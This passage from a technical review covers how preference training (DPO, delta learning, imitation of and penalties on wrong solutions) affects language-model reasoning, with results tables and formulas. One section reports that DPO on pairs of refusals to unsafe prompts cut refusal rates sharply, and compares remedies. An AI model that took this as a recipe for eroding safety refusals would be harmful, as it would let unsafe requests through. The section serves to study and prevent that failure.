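\text{CHES} = H^+ \cdot H^- - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2
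$$

A higher score predicts more displacement. The score is 0 if the two sums are identical and $-\lVert H^+ \rVert^2$ if they are at right angles. In the underlying theorem, each pair of positions has its own coefficient. Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients were mostly positive and simplified the formula by setting them all to 1.

To test the score, they used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, took five groups of 512 pairs ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and ran DPO on each group separately. Chosen answers gained log-probability in the lowest-scoring groups and lost more of it as the scores rose. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement. The score may have predicted it partly because of length, since longer rejected answers tend to get higher scores. For their later experiments, they divided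 each sum by the number of tokens in the answer.

If a lexically perturbed negative shares nearly all its text with the original solution, their average embeddings should be nearly equal. That puts the length-normalized score near 0, which is the maximum for embeddings of equal size. Edited pairs should therefore be at high risk, even though edit distance is generally a poor guide to risk. The risk is greater in mathematics because few answers to a problem are correct, so almost any displacement is catastrophic, as Razin and colleagues point out.

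### Refusal training that backfired, and three remedies

In a safety experiment, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench. A judge model identified the refusals, which were ranked above compliant answers. If both answers refused or both complied, a reward model ranked them. Both models already refused most of the time, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts.

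DPO on these pairs made the models refuse less often, when it should have made them refuse more. Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. Training the models to prefer one refusal over another had made compliance more likely, much as training for "No" over "Never" had raised the probability of "Yes".

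Razin and colleagues compared three remedies:

- **Filtering the pairs.** Keeping only the 5% with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates above their starting point. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but with more than that, refusal rates fell again.
- **Adding an imitation term to the loss.** This also prevented the drop, but refusal rates rose less than with filtering.
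- **Using different data.** Training on answers that various other models had written and people had labelled caused no displacement.

The filter mainly removed pairs in which both answers were refusals or both complied. Pairs of right and wrong mathematics solutions already differ in outcome, so it is unclear how much the filter would help there. Razin and colleagues leave its value for general instruction following to future work. But the imitation term has some support in mathematics, since RISE did slightly worse without one.

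### The delta learning hypothesis

A pair of answers can also differ too little in quality. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that preference training can improve a model even if the chosen answer is no better than what the model already writes. Under this hypothesis, the improvement depends on the quality gap, or delta, between the chosen answer and the rejected one.

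They first tested this on something easy to count, the number of bold headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average.

| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

SFT made the model's outputs more like the examples, while DPO exaggerated the difference between the chosen and rejected responses far beyond what the examples contained. DPO amplified a shortcut so strongly that the model ended up turning almost every word into a heading.

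The idea also worked for general training. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, to prefer answers from the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 to answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Its average on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which has answers from much larger models and labels from GPT-4o, gave 63.0. The Qwen pairs worked even though GPT-4o rated the larger model's answer as better in only 80.5% of them.

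A proof for a simple classifier helps to explain this. Let the unit vector $\theta^*$ represent perfect judgment, and let $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ be the unit vectors of the two teachers that supply the chosen and rejected labels. Training moves the student, on average, in the direction $\theta_c - \theta_r$. The part of this movement that points towards perfect judgment is

$$
(\theta_c - \theta_r)\cdot\theta^* = \cos(\theta_c, \theta^*) - \cos(\theta_r, \theta^*)
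$$

which is positive whenever the chosen teacher is the more accurate one. Teachers with accuracies of 70% and 60% have cosines of 0.59 and 0.31, so the useful part is 0.28. The rest of the movement comes from the teachers' errors. In a high-dimensional space, these are nearly at right angles to the student's own errors and do little harm if training stops in time. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs would improve a student that is already 80% accurate.

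To see how large the gap should be, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 5. Performance rose with the average gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off.

Training on two datasets made the model worse. Both took their chosen answers from the 72-billion-parameter model and their rejected answers from the 32- and 14-billion-parameter models. The probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers fell during training, an effect called likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the model's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour.

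### Quality gaps in reasoning

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, applied the hypothesis to reasoning models. They trained Nemotron-8B with DPO on up to 16,500 mathematics problems and tested it on mathematics, on science and other academic subjects (STEM), and on code. They distinguish the gap between two generators, meaning the difference in ability between the models that wrote the answers, from the gap within a single pair. To measure the second, a judge model graded each solution from 1 to 5 on five qualities:

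- **Factuality:** the solution uses the values and conditions in the problem.
- **Strategy coherence:** the overall plan suits the problem.
- **Step coherence:** each step follows from the one before.
- **Computational precision:** the calculations are correct.
- **Signal-to-noise:** the text contains little repetition or digression.

In mathematics, training on weak preference pairs helped about as much as training on strong ones. Each weak pair ranked an answer from s1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, above one from s1-3B, with no check on whether either was right. The strong pairs came from DeepSeek-R1 solutions sorted by final answer. Supervised fine-tuning on the s1-7B answers made the model worse.

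Lee and colleagues then kept s1-3B as the source of rejected answers and used increasingly strong models for the chosen ones. Mathematics scores hardly changed, but STEM and code scores improved steadily. The gap in step coherence grew from 0.96 with s1-7B to 2.08 with Nemotron-49B, and the gaps in the other four qualities widened too. Lee and colleagues suggest that mathematics scores levelled off because the base model was already good at mathematics.

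They attribute the gains in STEM and code to the wider gap, but the chosen answers also improved. Keeping the chosen model fixed and weakening the rejected one would separate the two explanations. Experiments by Geng and colleagues lend some support to the gap explanation, since improving the chosen answers beyond the trained model's own level added little.

Lee and colleagues next tested whether the final answer matters. They built four datasets from the same 3,500 problems, and Nemotron-4B wrote both solutions in every pair. The base model scored about 71.1% in mathematics.

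| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Mathematics | STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 73.0% (best) | 57.26% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 71.9% (worst) | 57.09% |
| Right | Right | in between | 56.72% |
| Wrong | Right | in between | 56.63% |

All four datasets improved the model's performance in mathematics, including the one with every label reversed. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what the model learns comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than from whether the answer is right.

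That explanation is hard to accept for the reversed pairs, because wrong solutions would need to contain better reasoning than right ones on average. The paper gives no quality grades for these four datasets. The result also fits poorly with the delta learning hypothesis, under which a reversed gap should do harm, as it did with the headings. Some of the gain over the base model may come from Lee and colleagues keeping the best checkpoint from each run. Chance could also account for much of the ranking, since the spread between the datasets is only 1.1 points.

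Finally, they selected the pairs from s1-32B and s1-3B with the largest gaps in each quality. The best sets of 1,000 pairs raised accuracy by up to 2 points on easier mathematics and 2.3 on harder mathematics. On the harder problems, each set of 5,000 pairs came within 0.65 points of the 60% accuracy reached with all 16,500 pairs. Selecting by step coherence helped most consistently. However, they did not test 5,000 random pairs, so the result may show only that 5,000 pairs are enough. The advantage of step coherence over strategy coherence is also uncertain, because the two sets of 1,000 pairs overlapped by 87%.

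### Closeness in wording, in quality and in difficulty

These findings and the case for hard negatives measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict, even though the findings favor answers that are far apart and the case for hard negatives favors answers that are close together. Two answers can be close in wording, close in quality, or difficult for the current model to tell apart, and none of these implies the others. The table compares four texts with the correct kennel solution, for a model that can multiply but is weak at averages.

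| Text | Wording | Quality | Difficulty for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same solution ending in 21 × 7 = 174 | Close | Worse | Low |
| The argument from average rations, ending in 140 | Distant | Worse | High |
| A different correct solution, ending in 147,000 grams | Distant | Equal | High, since there is no error to find |
| The solution about Brad and Jeff | Distant | Worse | Low |

Winston's near miss was close to an arch in description but clearly not one. The best wrong answers in Hamdan and Yuret's experiment were close in topic to the right one but still wrong. The plausible negatives of Di and colleagues were difficult for a reward model, and the reward for a wrong answer kept them incorrect. All of these negatives could still be much worse than the right answer. The pairs that failed were close in quality, such as two refusals, or a marked passage and an unmarked one that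 answered the query equally well.

A developer who selects pairs only for difficulty will collect both near misses and pairs whose answers are equally good, and needs a separate check of correctness or quality to remove the equally good pairs. That check won't prevent likelihood displacement, which depends on how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers are and can occur even when a near miss is labelled correctly.

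The evidence for wide gaps also has a weakness, because Geng and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both widened the quality gap mainly by changing which models wrote the answers. This also changes the wording and probably makes the answers in each pair easier to tell apart. An experiment that varied quality while holding both of these fixed would show how much of the benefit comes from quality.

### Why rejecting correct answers did harm in only one study

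Using correct answers as rejected examples lowered mathematics scores by more than 6 points in Di and colleagues' experiments, but Lee and colleagues saw small gains with two datasets in which every rejected answer was correct. No experiment has explained the difference, so what follows is conjecture.

The most obvious possible cause is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Di and colleagues used $10^{-5}$, 200 times the $5 \times 10^{-8}$ that Lee and colleagues used. At the lower rate, bad labels may have changed the model too little to damage it, especially since Lee and colleagues kept the best checkpoint. But the high rate can't be the only cause, because training at the same rate improved the model when the rejected answers were wrong.

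The source of the answers may also matter. In the four datasets of Lee and colleagues, one model wrote both sides of each pair, so its general style largely cancelled out. Di and colleagues took the chosen answers from the model in training and the rejected ones from a generator trained to score highly on a reward model. If the rejected answers were consistently more careful or better organized, DPO would have trained the model away from those qualities on every problem. Running Lee and colleagues' four datasets at the higher learning rate would help separate the two explanations. If the reversed pairs still did no harm, the source of the answers would be the more likely cause.

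## Imitating wrong solutions and penalising them

Supervised fine-tuning on a wrong solution makes a model more likely to write it, while reinforcement learning makes the model less likely to. Researchers have reported better reasoning from both methods, but these findings conflict less than they appear to. Many of the "wrong" solutions in one imitation experiment were probably correct. Even a truly wrong solution often contains sound steps that a model can learn by imitation, and a penalty hardly changes steps the model is already sure of.

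### Fine-tuning on wrong solutions alone

Tian and colleagues had Qwen3-8B solve problems from OpenMathReasoning, a mathematics collection, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They labelled a solution positive if its final answer matched the key and negative otherwise, and discarded solutions longer than 8,192 tokens to keep only complete chains of reasoning. They then fine-tuned five models for 20 epochs (passes through the data) on only the positives, only an equal number of negatives, or both. The training text did not mark the negatives as wrong.

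The table shows average scores for Qwen2.5-7B after training on about 3,600 mathematics solutions of one kind, or on both kinds. General reasoning covers MMLU, its harder version MMLU-Pro, and BBH, a collection of varied puzzles.

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning | Planning and medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.95 | 44.49 | 43.03 |
| Positives | 53.51 | 51.44 | 50.99 |
| Negatives | 53.48 | 66.19 | 55.40 |
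| Both | 52.66 | 65.60 | 55.17 |

Training on negative solutions improved mathematics as much as training on positive ones, but it produced scores almost 15 points higher in general reasoning. Across all five models, that gap averaged 11.97 points.

Tian and colleagues credit the variety of the negatives. Solutions can fail in many more ways than they can succeed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the failures into nine types with 22 subtypes. They think this variety makes the training loss fall more slowly and keeps the model from overfitting to a few solution templates. It also spreads the model's probabilities more evenly across possible next tokens. After training on negatives, the entropy of these probabilities, which measures that spread, was about 36% higher during reasoning, and the model wrote words such as "maybe" and "wait" more often.

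The scores during training fit the overfitting explanation poorly. At the earliest reported checkpoint, after five epochs, Qwen2.5-7B scored 30.3% on MMLU-Pro when trained on positives and 44.0% when trained on negatives. Steadily worse overfitting on the positives should have lowered the first score from there, but it rose to 32.7% by epoch 20. Most of the gap between the two kinds of data had appeared within the first five epochs.

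To use positives and negatives together, Tian and colleagues propose gain-based loss weighting (GLOW), which gives more weight to examples that the model is slow to learn. If $\ell_i^{(t)}$ is the loss on example $i$ in epoch $t$, its progress and its weight are

$$
\Delta_i^{(t)} = \ell_i^{(t-1)} - \ell_i^{(t)}, \qquad
w_i^{(t)} = \alpha\left(1 - \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_i^{(t)}\big)\right)
$$

where $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\beta$ sets how sharply the weight responds to progress. Every weight is 1 in the first epoch. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 12$, an example whose loss has not changed gets a weight of 0.5, and one whose loss has fallen by 0.1 gets 0.23.

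Early in training, up to 80% of the most heavily weighted examples were negatives, and the share later approached half. Compared with unweighted training on the same mixture, GLOW raised the three averages for Qwen2.5-7B to 55.18, 67.25 and 55.85. After reinforcement learning on GSM8K, the model scored 76.47% on MMLU when it had started from GLOW and 72.82% when it had started from ordinary SFT.

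The average difference between positives and negatives probably explains little of GLOW's effect. In the first five epochs on the MMLU data, the average loss on positives fell at most 0.023 per epoch faster than the average loss on negatives, which would change a weight by only about 14%. Differences between individual examples may matter more.

### How many of the negatives were wrong

Gemini's sorting raises a problem for the whole comparison. It attributed 2,599 of the 3,660 mathematics negatives (71%) to faults in the evaluation system, either a wrong answer key or a misread answer. If Gemini sorted accurately, only 1,061 of the negatives contained a real error, and the model meant to imitate wrong solutions mostly imitated correct ones that had been marked wrong. Tian and colleagues nonetheless count this category among the nine types of error that make the negatives diverse.

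Gemini's count may be too high. Its prompt required it to name one category for every solution, so it could have attributed the mismatch to an error in the answer key whenever it failed to find the mistake in the solution. An independent check of a few hundred solutions would show how many were correct.

The MMLU data provide a better test, because Gemini attributed only 2,024 of the 8,697 negatives (23%) to errors in the evaluation system. Logical errors were the largest category, with 4,116. The next table compares the two datasets by their results on tests outside the subject of training, averaged over the five models.

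| Training data | Negatives blamed on the evaluation system | Lead of negatives over positives |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 71% | 11.97 points in general reasoning, 4.11 in planning and medicine |
| MMLU | 23% | 1.98 points in mathematics, 1.35 in planning and medicine |

The negatives lost most of their advantage in the dataset where more of them were wrong, as one would expect if much of that advantage came from correct solutions among them. However, the two datasets also differ in subject and in which tests are out of domain.

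One of the four mathematics tests, AMC23, has only 40 problems, and each model answered them once, so a single problem changes the score by 2.5 points. Without that test, all five models still scored higher in mathematics after training on the MMLU negatives than after training on the positives, by 0.6 to 4.9 points. In general reasoning, the subject of training, the four Qwen models scored 2.3 to 5.0 points higher with the positives. On unfamiliar tests, imitating mostly wrong solutions therefore seems about as useful as imitating correct ones, and on familiar tests somewhat less useful.

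Mislabelling alone cannot explain the large gap after mathematics training, since two sets of mostly correct solutions should give similar results. The sets may have contained different problems, because a model fails more often on hard problems and on those with wrong answer keys. Tian and colleagues matched the number of solutions but do not say that they matched the problems.

Answer format could also matter. Untrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.47% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would give about 10%, so the score depends heavily on whether the grading program can read an answer. The positive examples all had answers that the program could match to a key. A model trained only on those may have learned a narrower way of ending a solution, which then failed on multiple-choice questions. Counting each trained model's unreadable answers would test this conjecture.

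Some of the negatives were certainly wrong, but a model can still learn a lot from them. A model that imitates one of these solutions, for example, practises one misreading and a dozen sound steps. The problem gives a graph of the distance Sam drove between 6 and 11 a.m. and asks for the average speed. The solution reads each vertical unit as 40 miles instead of 20. It then correctly subtracts the times, adds up the distances as a check and divides 320 by 5 to get 64 miles per hour, twice the right answer.

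Whether imitating wrong solutions helps or harms a model probably depends partly on what the model has already learned. When Di and colleagues fine-tuned three models on wrong solutions after reinforcement learning, the average scores of all three fell. By then the models may have had little left to learn from the sound steps in those solutions.

### Closeness to the model's own writing

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) suggest another reason wrong solutions can be useful, that they resemble what the student model would write. The researchers fine-tuned small models on correct solutions written by people and on solutions from a stronger model, Gemma-2-27B-IT, which they separated by whether the final answer was correct. The table gives the highest accuracy that Gemma-2-2B reached during training. MBPP tests short Python programs. In Countdown, a model must combine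 three or four given numbers to reach a target, and the dataset has no human solutions.

| Test | Human solutions | Model's solutions, wrong answer | Model's solutions, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| MATH | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| MBPP | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Countdown | – | 16% | 36% |

Training on solutions with wrong answers beat training on human solutions on every test that had both. But the human solutions were a weak baseline on MATH, where the untrained model also reached 17% with four worked examples in its prompt. Training on solutions with right answers did better still on three of the four tests. GSM8K may have been the exception because of how the problems were chosen. The stronger model produced only 594 usable wrong solutions there, presumably on the harder problems, while Chandra and colleagues drew the correct solutions at random.

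They measured closeness by the student's loss at the start of training, which is low for text to which the student already assigns high probability. On MATH, the loss was 0.86 for human solutions and just under 0.6 for both kinds of model-written solution. Three controls test how far closeness explains the results.

Gemma-2-27B-IT paraphrased the human solutions, keeping their logic and answers. This raised the accuracy of Gemma-2-2B on MATH from 17% to 20%, and that of the larger Gemma-2-9B from 30% to 37%, above every other dataset. The solutions' perplexity for the student fell only from 3.996 to 3.873, which seems a small change for such a gain. Format could have contributed, since in a published example the paraphrase ends with the "Final Answer" sentence that the prompt requests, while the human solution lacks it.

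**Fabricated reasoning.** Chandra and colleagues asked the same stronger model for solutions in which every step was wrong. One multiplies the number of lemons per gallon of lemonade by the square root of the number of lemons. They mixed these solutions with others that had right answers.

| Training data | Accuracy on MATH | Loss at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 17% | 0.86 |
| Right answers | 23% | 0.57 |
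| Ordinary wrong answers | 19% | 0.58 |
| 25% fabricated | 18% | 0.55 |
| 50% fabricated | 14% | 0.59 |
| 75% fabricated | 12% | 0.58 |
| 100% fabricated | 8% | 0.59 |

The starting loss hardly changed while accuracy fell by 15 points, so closeness cannot be enough on its own. The steps also have to be mostly sound. Ordinary wrong solutions did about as well as a mixture in which a quarter of the reasoning was fabricated.

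Over five random seeds, mean accuracy on MATH was 16.2% after training on human solutions, 18.3% after training on wrong answers and 22.3% after training on right ones. The standard deviations were below one point, so this order is unlikely to be due to chance. Training on wrong answers also gave higher accuracy than training on human solutions at all six combinations of batch size and learning rate tested.

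Chandra and colleagues examined ten solutions with right answers and ten with wrong answers from Gemma-2-27B-IT. Four of the ten with right answers had faulty reasoning, and six of the ten with wrong answers had only minor faults, which supports the idea that a final answer is a poor guide to the steps. One problem asks how many ways a student can choose four courses out of six, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. Rejection sampling would keep a solution that reaches the right answer, 9, by luck, after counting the same three programmes three times. It would reject a better argument that splits the problem into the right cases but gets 15 because it counts six choices instead of three in two of them.

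Closeness to the student's writing can explain why a model's wrong solutions beat human ones, but not the results of Tian and colleagues. Their positives and negatives came from the same model, so both should have been about equally close.

### Training on penalties alone

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards penalizes wrong solutions instead of imitating them. All the solutions in a group respond to the same prompt, so the negatives never come from other prompts, and the results on borrowed questions and answers don't directly apply to them.

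To find out what the penalties contribute, Zhu and colleagues split the training loss into two parts:

$$
\mathcal{L}(\theta) =
\underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]}_{\text{positive sample reinforcement}}
\;+\;
\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{y\ \text{wrong}} \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]}_{\text{negative sample reinforcement}}
$$

Positive sample reinforcement (PSR) trains only on the model's correct solutions, and negative sample reinforcement (NSR) only on its wrong ones.

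If training could sum over every possible solution, rewarding correct solutions and penalising wrong ones would be equivalent. Each solution is either correct or wrong, so the total probabilities of the two groups add up to 1, and lowering one raises the other by the same amount. In practice, training uses only a few samples, so the two methods behave differently.

The difference shows up in the *logits*, the scores that the softmax function turns into token probabilities. Suppose the model samples token $y$ as part of a solution. Let $\pi_y$ be the probability of that token and $\pi_v$ the probability of some other token $v$. In the analysis by Zhu and colleagues, a penalty changes the logits in proportion to

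$$
-\pi_y(1-\pi_y)\ \text{ for the sampled token}, \qquad +\pi_y\,\pi_v\ \text{ for each other token}
$$

and a reward reverses both signs.

In a hypothetical example, a model solving the kennel problem has just written "The Bulldogs eat". Its next token can be "3", which leaves out a dog; "2", which begins 2 × 3; or "6", which gives the total directly. "3" always leads to a wrong answer, and the other two always lead to a right one.

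| Next token | Probability | Penalty after sampling "3" | Reward after sampling "2" | Reward after sampling "6" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 30% | +0.15 | +0.21 | −0.06 |
| 6 | 20% | +0.10 | −0.06 | +0.16 |

The two reward columns add up to the penalty column, as the equivalence requires. But if the model samples only "2", the reward makes "6" less likely, although "6" is also correct. The model then samples "6" less often, which gives that token fewer chances to recover. Over many steps, this can narrow the model to a few ways of solving each problem. The penalty raises the probabilities of both correct tokens, in proportion to their current values.

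The formula also limits the damage to correct steps in a wrong solution. If the model is 99% sure of "18" after "15 + 3 =", the penalty on that token is about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for a token at 50%. The model therefore keeps much of the arithmetic and grammar it used in a failed solution. For the same reason, a penalty removes confident mistakes slowly. A penalty doesn't show which alternative is right, so if the model's second choice were wrong too, that choice would gain the most probability until the model sampled it and was penalised again.

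### Accuracy in one attempt and in many

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from MATH, with eight solutions per problem, and then sampled 256 solutions to each test problem. They report *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If $c$ of the $n$ sampled solutions to a problem are correct, the estimate for that problem is

$$
\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}
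$$

If 8 of 256 solutions are correct, pass@1 is 3% and pass@16 is about 41%. A model with a high pass@1 is reliable, while one with a high pass@256 can solve a wide range of problems at least occasionally.

PPO, in the table, is a common reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates the value of each partial solution with a separate model.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
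|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| PSR | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| NSR | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, penalties alone raised pass@1 by 12.5 points, almost as much as the standard methods, and did not lower pass@256. Rewards alone lowered pass@256 by 5.7 points. The entropy of the model's output fell quickly under PSR and stayed close to its original level under NSR, which fits the example with "2" and "6". The pass@256 differences on AIME 2025 are less reliable, because it has only 30 problems and the gap between NSR and the untrained model is two problems. The comparison with GRPO and PPO is not exact either, because only the GRPO and PPO runs included a penalty for drifting from the original model.

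NSR left pass@256 on MATH unchanged, which suggests that it made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. An experiment with Qwen3-4B supports the same interpretation. This model can answer with or without an extended "thinking" stage, and it scored 94.5% on MATH with thinking before any further training. When Zhu and colleagues trained it with thinking switched off, NSR raised its accuracy in that mode to 94.0% and GRPO raised it to 93.9%, while PSR gave no improvement.

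Performance under NSR, which uses only penalties, declined noticeably after hundreds of training steps. Weighted-REINFORCE avoided the decline by keeping the rewards at a tenth of their usual weight, and it scored best or nearly best in most comparisons. Both models in these experiments belong to the Qwen family, whose scores can rise even with a random training signal. The version that Zhu and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2025 adds Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

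NSR gives every wrong solution the same reward, whereas ConSPO's InfoNCE loss most heavily penalises those the model is most likely to generate. This should help when those solutions are actually wrong, but it would also concentrate the penalty on correct solutions that the checker has rejected.

### Long chains of reasoning

The models in the main NSR experiment wrote fairly short solutions. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, using two models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned to write long chains of thought. They trained both with GRPO on about 40,000 mathematics problems. After calculating the weight of every solution in a group as usual, they removed either the correct or the wrong solutions before updating the model.

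The table gives average scores on four tests outside the training domain and on four versions of AIME 2024 and AMC23 with noise added to the prompt. The paper's noise averages for the 7-billion-parameter model cover only AIME 2024, so the table instead averages that model's individual scores on all four versions.

| Solutions used | 1.5B, other tests | 1.5B, with noise | 7B, other tests | 7B, with noise |
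|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 41.3 | 38.5 | 59.8 | 42.6 |
| Correct only | 44.1 | 39.7 | 61.3 | 42.7 |
| Wrong only | 46.1 | 45.4 | 64.7 | 45.6 |
| Both | 44.9 | 42.4 | 64.7 | 44.4 |

Training on wrong solutions alone matched or beat training on both correct and wrong ones in all four columns. Correct solutions helped more with fitting the training conditions. When Mu and colleagues limited answers to 8,192 tokens, the maximum during training, the smaller model lost 3.8 points on AIME 2024 after training on correct solutions and 5.3 after training on wrong ones.

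Mu and colleagues attribute the results to how each kind of training distributes probability among possible solutions. Rewards concentrate probability on the correct solutions in the training data, which works well if those data are representative of future problems. Penalties make bad solutions less likely and leave the remaining probability spread over many others, some of which may work on problems unlike those in training.

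The lead on other tests is less general than the averages suggest. Most of the smaller model's advantage from training on wrong solutions rather than on both kinds came from one test, the science and engineering part of MMLU, where it scored 54.4% with wrong solutions and 49.8% with both. Training on both was slightly better on two of the other three tests. The smaller model also scored below 20% on GPQA under every kind of training, although guessing among the four options would give 25%. It must often have failed to give a readable answer, so these tests partly measure format, as the ones that Tian and colleagues used probably did.

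A longer experiment used three stages with increasing length limits. The smaller model averaged 47.5 over ten tests when all three stages used both correct and wrong solutions, 49.0 when all three used only wrong ones, and 49.6 when the first two used only wrong ones and the last used both. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' finding that a small contribution from correct solutions is useful.

The two studies weight wrong solutions differently. Zhu and colleagues gave every wrong solution a reward of −1, even when all eight attempts at a problem failed. Mu and colleagues used GRPO's weights, which are zero when the attempts at a problem are all wrong or all correct. This was the case for over half of the problems in their data, which therefore had no effect on training. GRPO also penalizes a rare failure more than a common one. A wrong solution among seven correct ones gets a weight of −2.65,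 while each of six wrong solutions beside two correct ones gets −0.58. Training with penalties alone worked under both schemes, so its benefit does not seem to depend on how wrong solutions are weighted.

### A teacher's wrong solutions

Penalties become less stable when the wrong solutions come from another model. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Negative Signals*, developed a method called REDI for reusing the failed attempts that developers usually discard when a stronger model writes training data. The student, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, first undergoes SFT on 78,000 correct solutions. It then trains on 53,000 pairs, each with a correct solution $y_w$ and a wrong solution $y_l$ to the same problem, using the loss

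$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{REDI}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|} + \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}\right]
$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a solution. At $\alpha = 0$ this is SFT on the correct solutions, and at $\alpha = 1$ the penalty is as strong as the reward. REDI uses a value in between.

Xu and colleagues arrived at this loss after trying DPO. When they matched the size of the initial training steps, a $\beta$ of 0.001 gave a peak of 80.9% on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, followed by a collapse in which both the correct and the wrong solutions rapidly became less likely. A $\beta$ of 0.1 was stable but peaked at 78.3%. The collapse resembles the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues described. REDI drops the reference model to reach a higher peak and weakens the penalty to prevent the collapse.

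| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on correct solutions, five epochs | 80.4% | 21.9% | 45.8% |
| The same, then REDI | 83.1% | 28.1% | 49.5% |

More SFT would probably not have produced this gain, because accuracy levelled off after about five epochs. But REDI keeps imitating correct solutions in its second stage, so its gain comes from contrasting correct and wrong solutions, whereas NSR isolates the effect of the penalties.

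REDI gives wrong solutions less weight than correct ones, while Weighted-REINFORCE gives them ten times as much weight as correct ones. Both can work, probably because REDI trains on a teacher's solutions and Weighted-REINFORCE on the model's own. A model that samples its own solutions is penalised only when it writes the mistake, so the penalties become rarer as the mistake does. A teacher's wrong solution stays in the dataset, however unlikely the student is to write it. The penalty also pushes down the logit of a token with probability $\pi$ by an amount proportional to $\alpha(1-\pi)$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on wrong solutions, and this push is strongest as $\pi$ approaches zero. The student can therefore keep lowering the probability of text it would never have written, which also affects similar correct text.

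REDI's data may also contain many false negatives. Xu and colleagues counted a solution as correct only if two automatic checkers both accepted it. This keeps wrong solutions out of the positives, but a correct solution becomes a negative if either checker wrongly rejects it.

### Explanations that fit both results

Imitating wrong solutions and penalising them can both help, partly because wrong solutions can contain sound steps. Performance declines when the reasoning is fabricated, which shows that imitation can teach those steps. Penalties can leave many of them intact because tokens the model predicts confidently receive only small updates. The two kinds of training therefore act mainly on different parts of the same text.

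Variety is another explanation for the benefits of both methods. Under both SFT and reinforcement learning, models that learned only from correct solutions had lower entropy than models that learned from wrong ones, and they gained less from extra attempts. In the experiments by Tian and colleagues, models trained on negatives had higher pass@k on unfamiliar tests for every $k$ from 4 to 32. Imitation adds variety by showing the model more kinds of reasoning, while penalties mostly preserve the variety it already had. Higher entropy is not valuable in itself, since a model that guessed at random would also have high entropy.

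Both kinds of training also seem to draw on abilities from earlier training. Imitating a few thousand wrong mathematics solutions raised Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score by 17 points. The solutions can't contain enough medicine or law to explain that gain, so they more likely taught the model to reason at length and finish with a readable answer. Penalties depend on existing abilities even more directly, because the probability they remove from a mistake goes to other outputs the model was already likely to produce.

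A solution that resembles the model's own writing is easier for the model to imitate. It is also more worthwhile to penalise, because lowering the probability of text that the model would almost never write frees very little probability for anything better.

Labelling errors, by contrast, affect the two methods in opposite ways, because imitating a correct solution that was marked wrong helps the model, while penalising it does harm. Such false negatives could account for much of the gain that Tian and colleagues found from imitation in mathematics, but in reinforcement learning they would have made penalties look less useful than they are. The penalty experiments are therefore stronger evidence that a model can learn from the errors themselves.

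## Whether the learned distinction carries over to other errors

A model that reliably rejects one kind of negative example may have learned what makes an answer right, or only how that kind of negative differs from the positives. Testing it on more negatives of the same kind can't show which.

### Matched and mismatched tests

A *matched test* uses negatives built the same way as the training negatives, and a *mismatched test* uses negatives built differently. Du and colleagues gave CoTZero a matched test, because they used word swaps in both training and testing.

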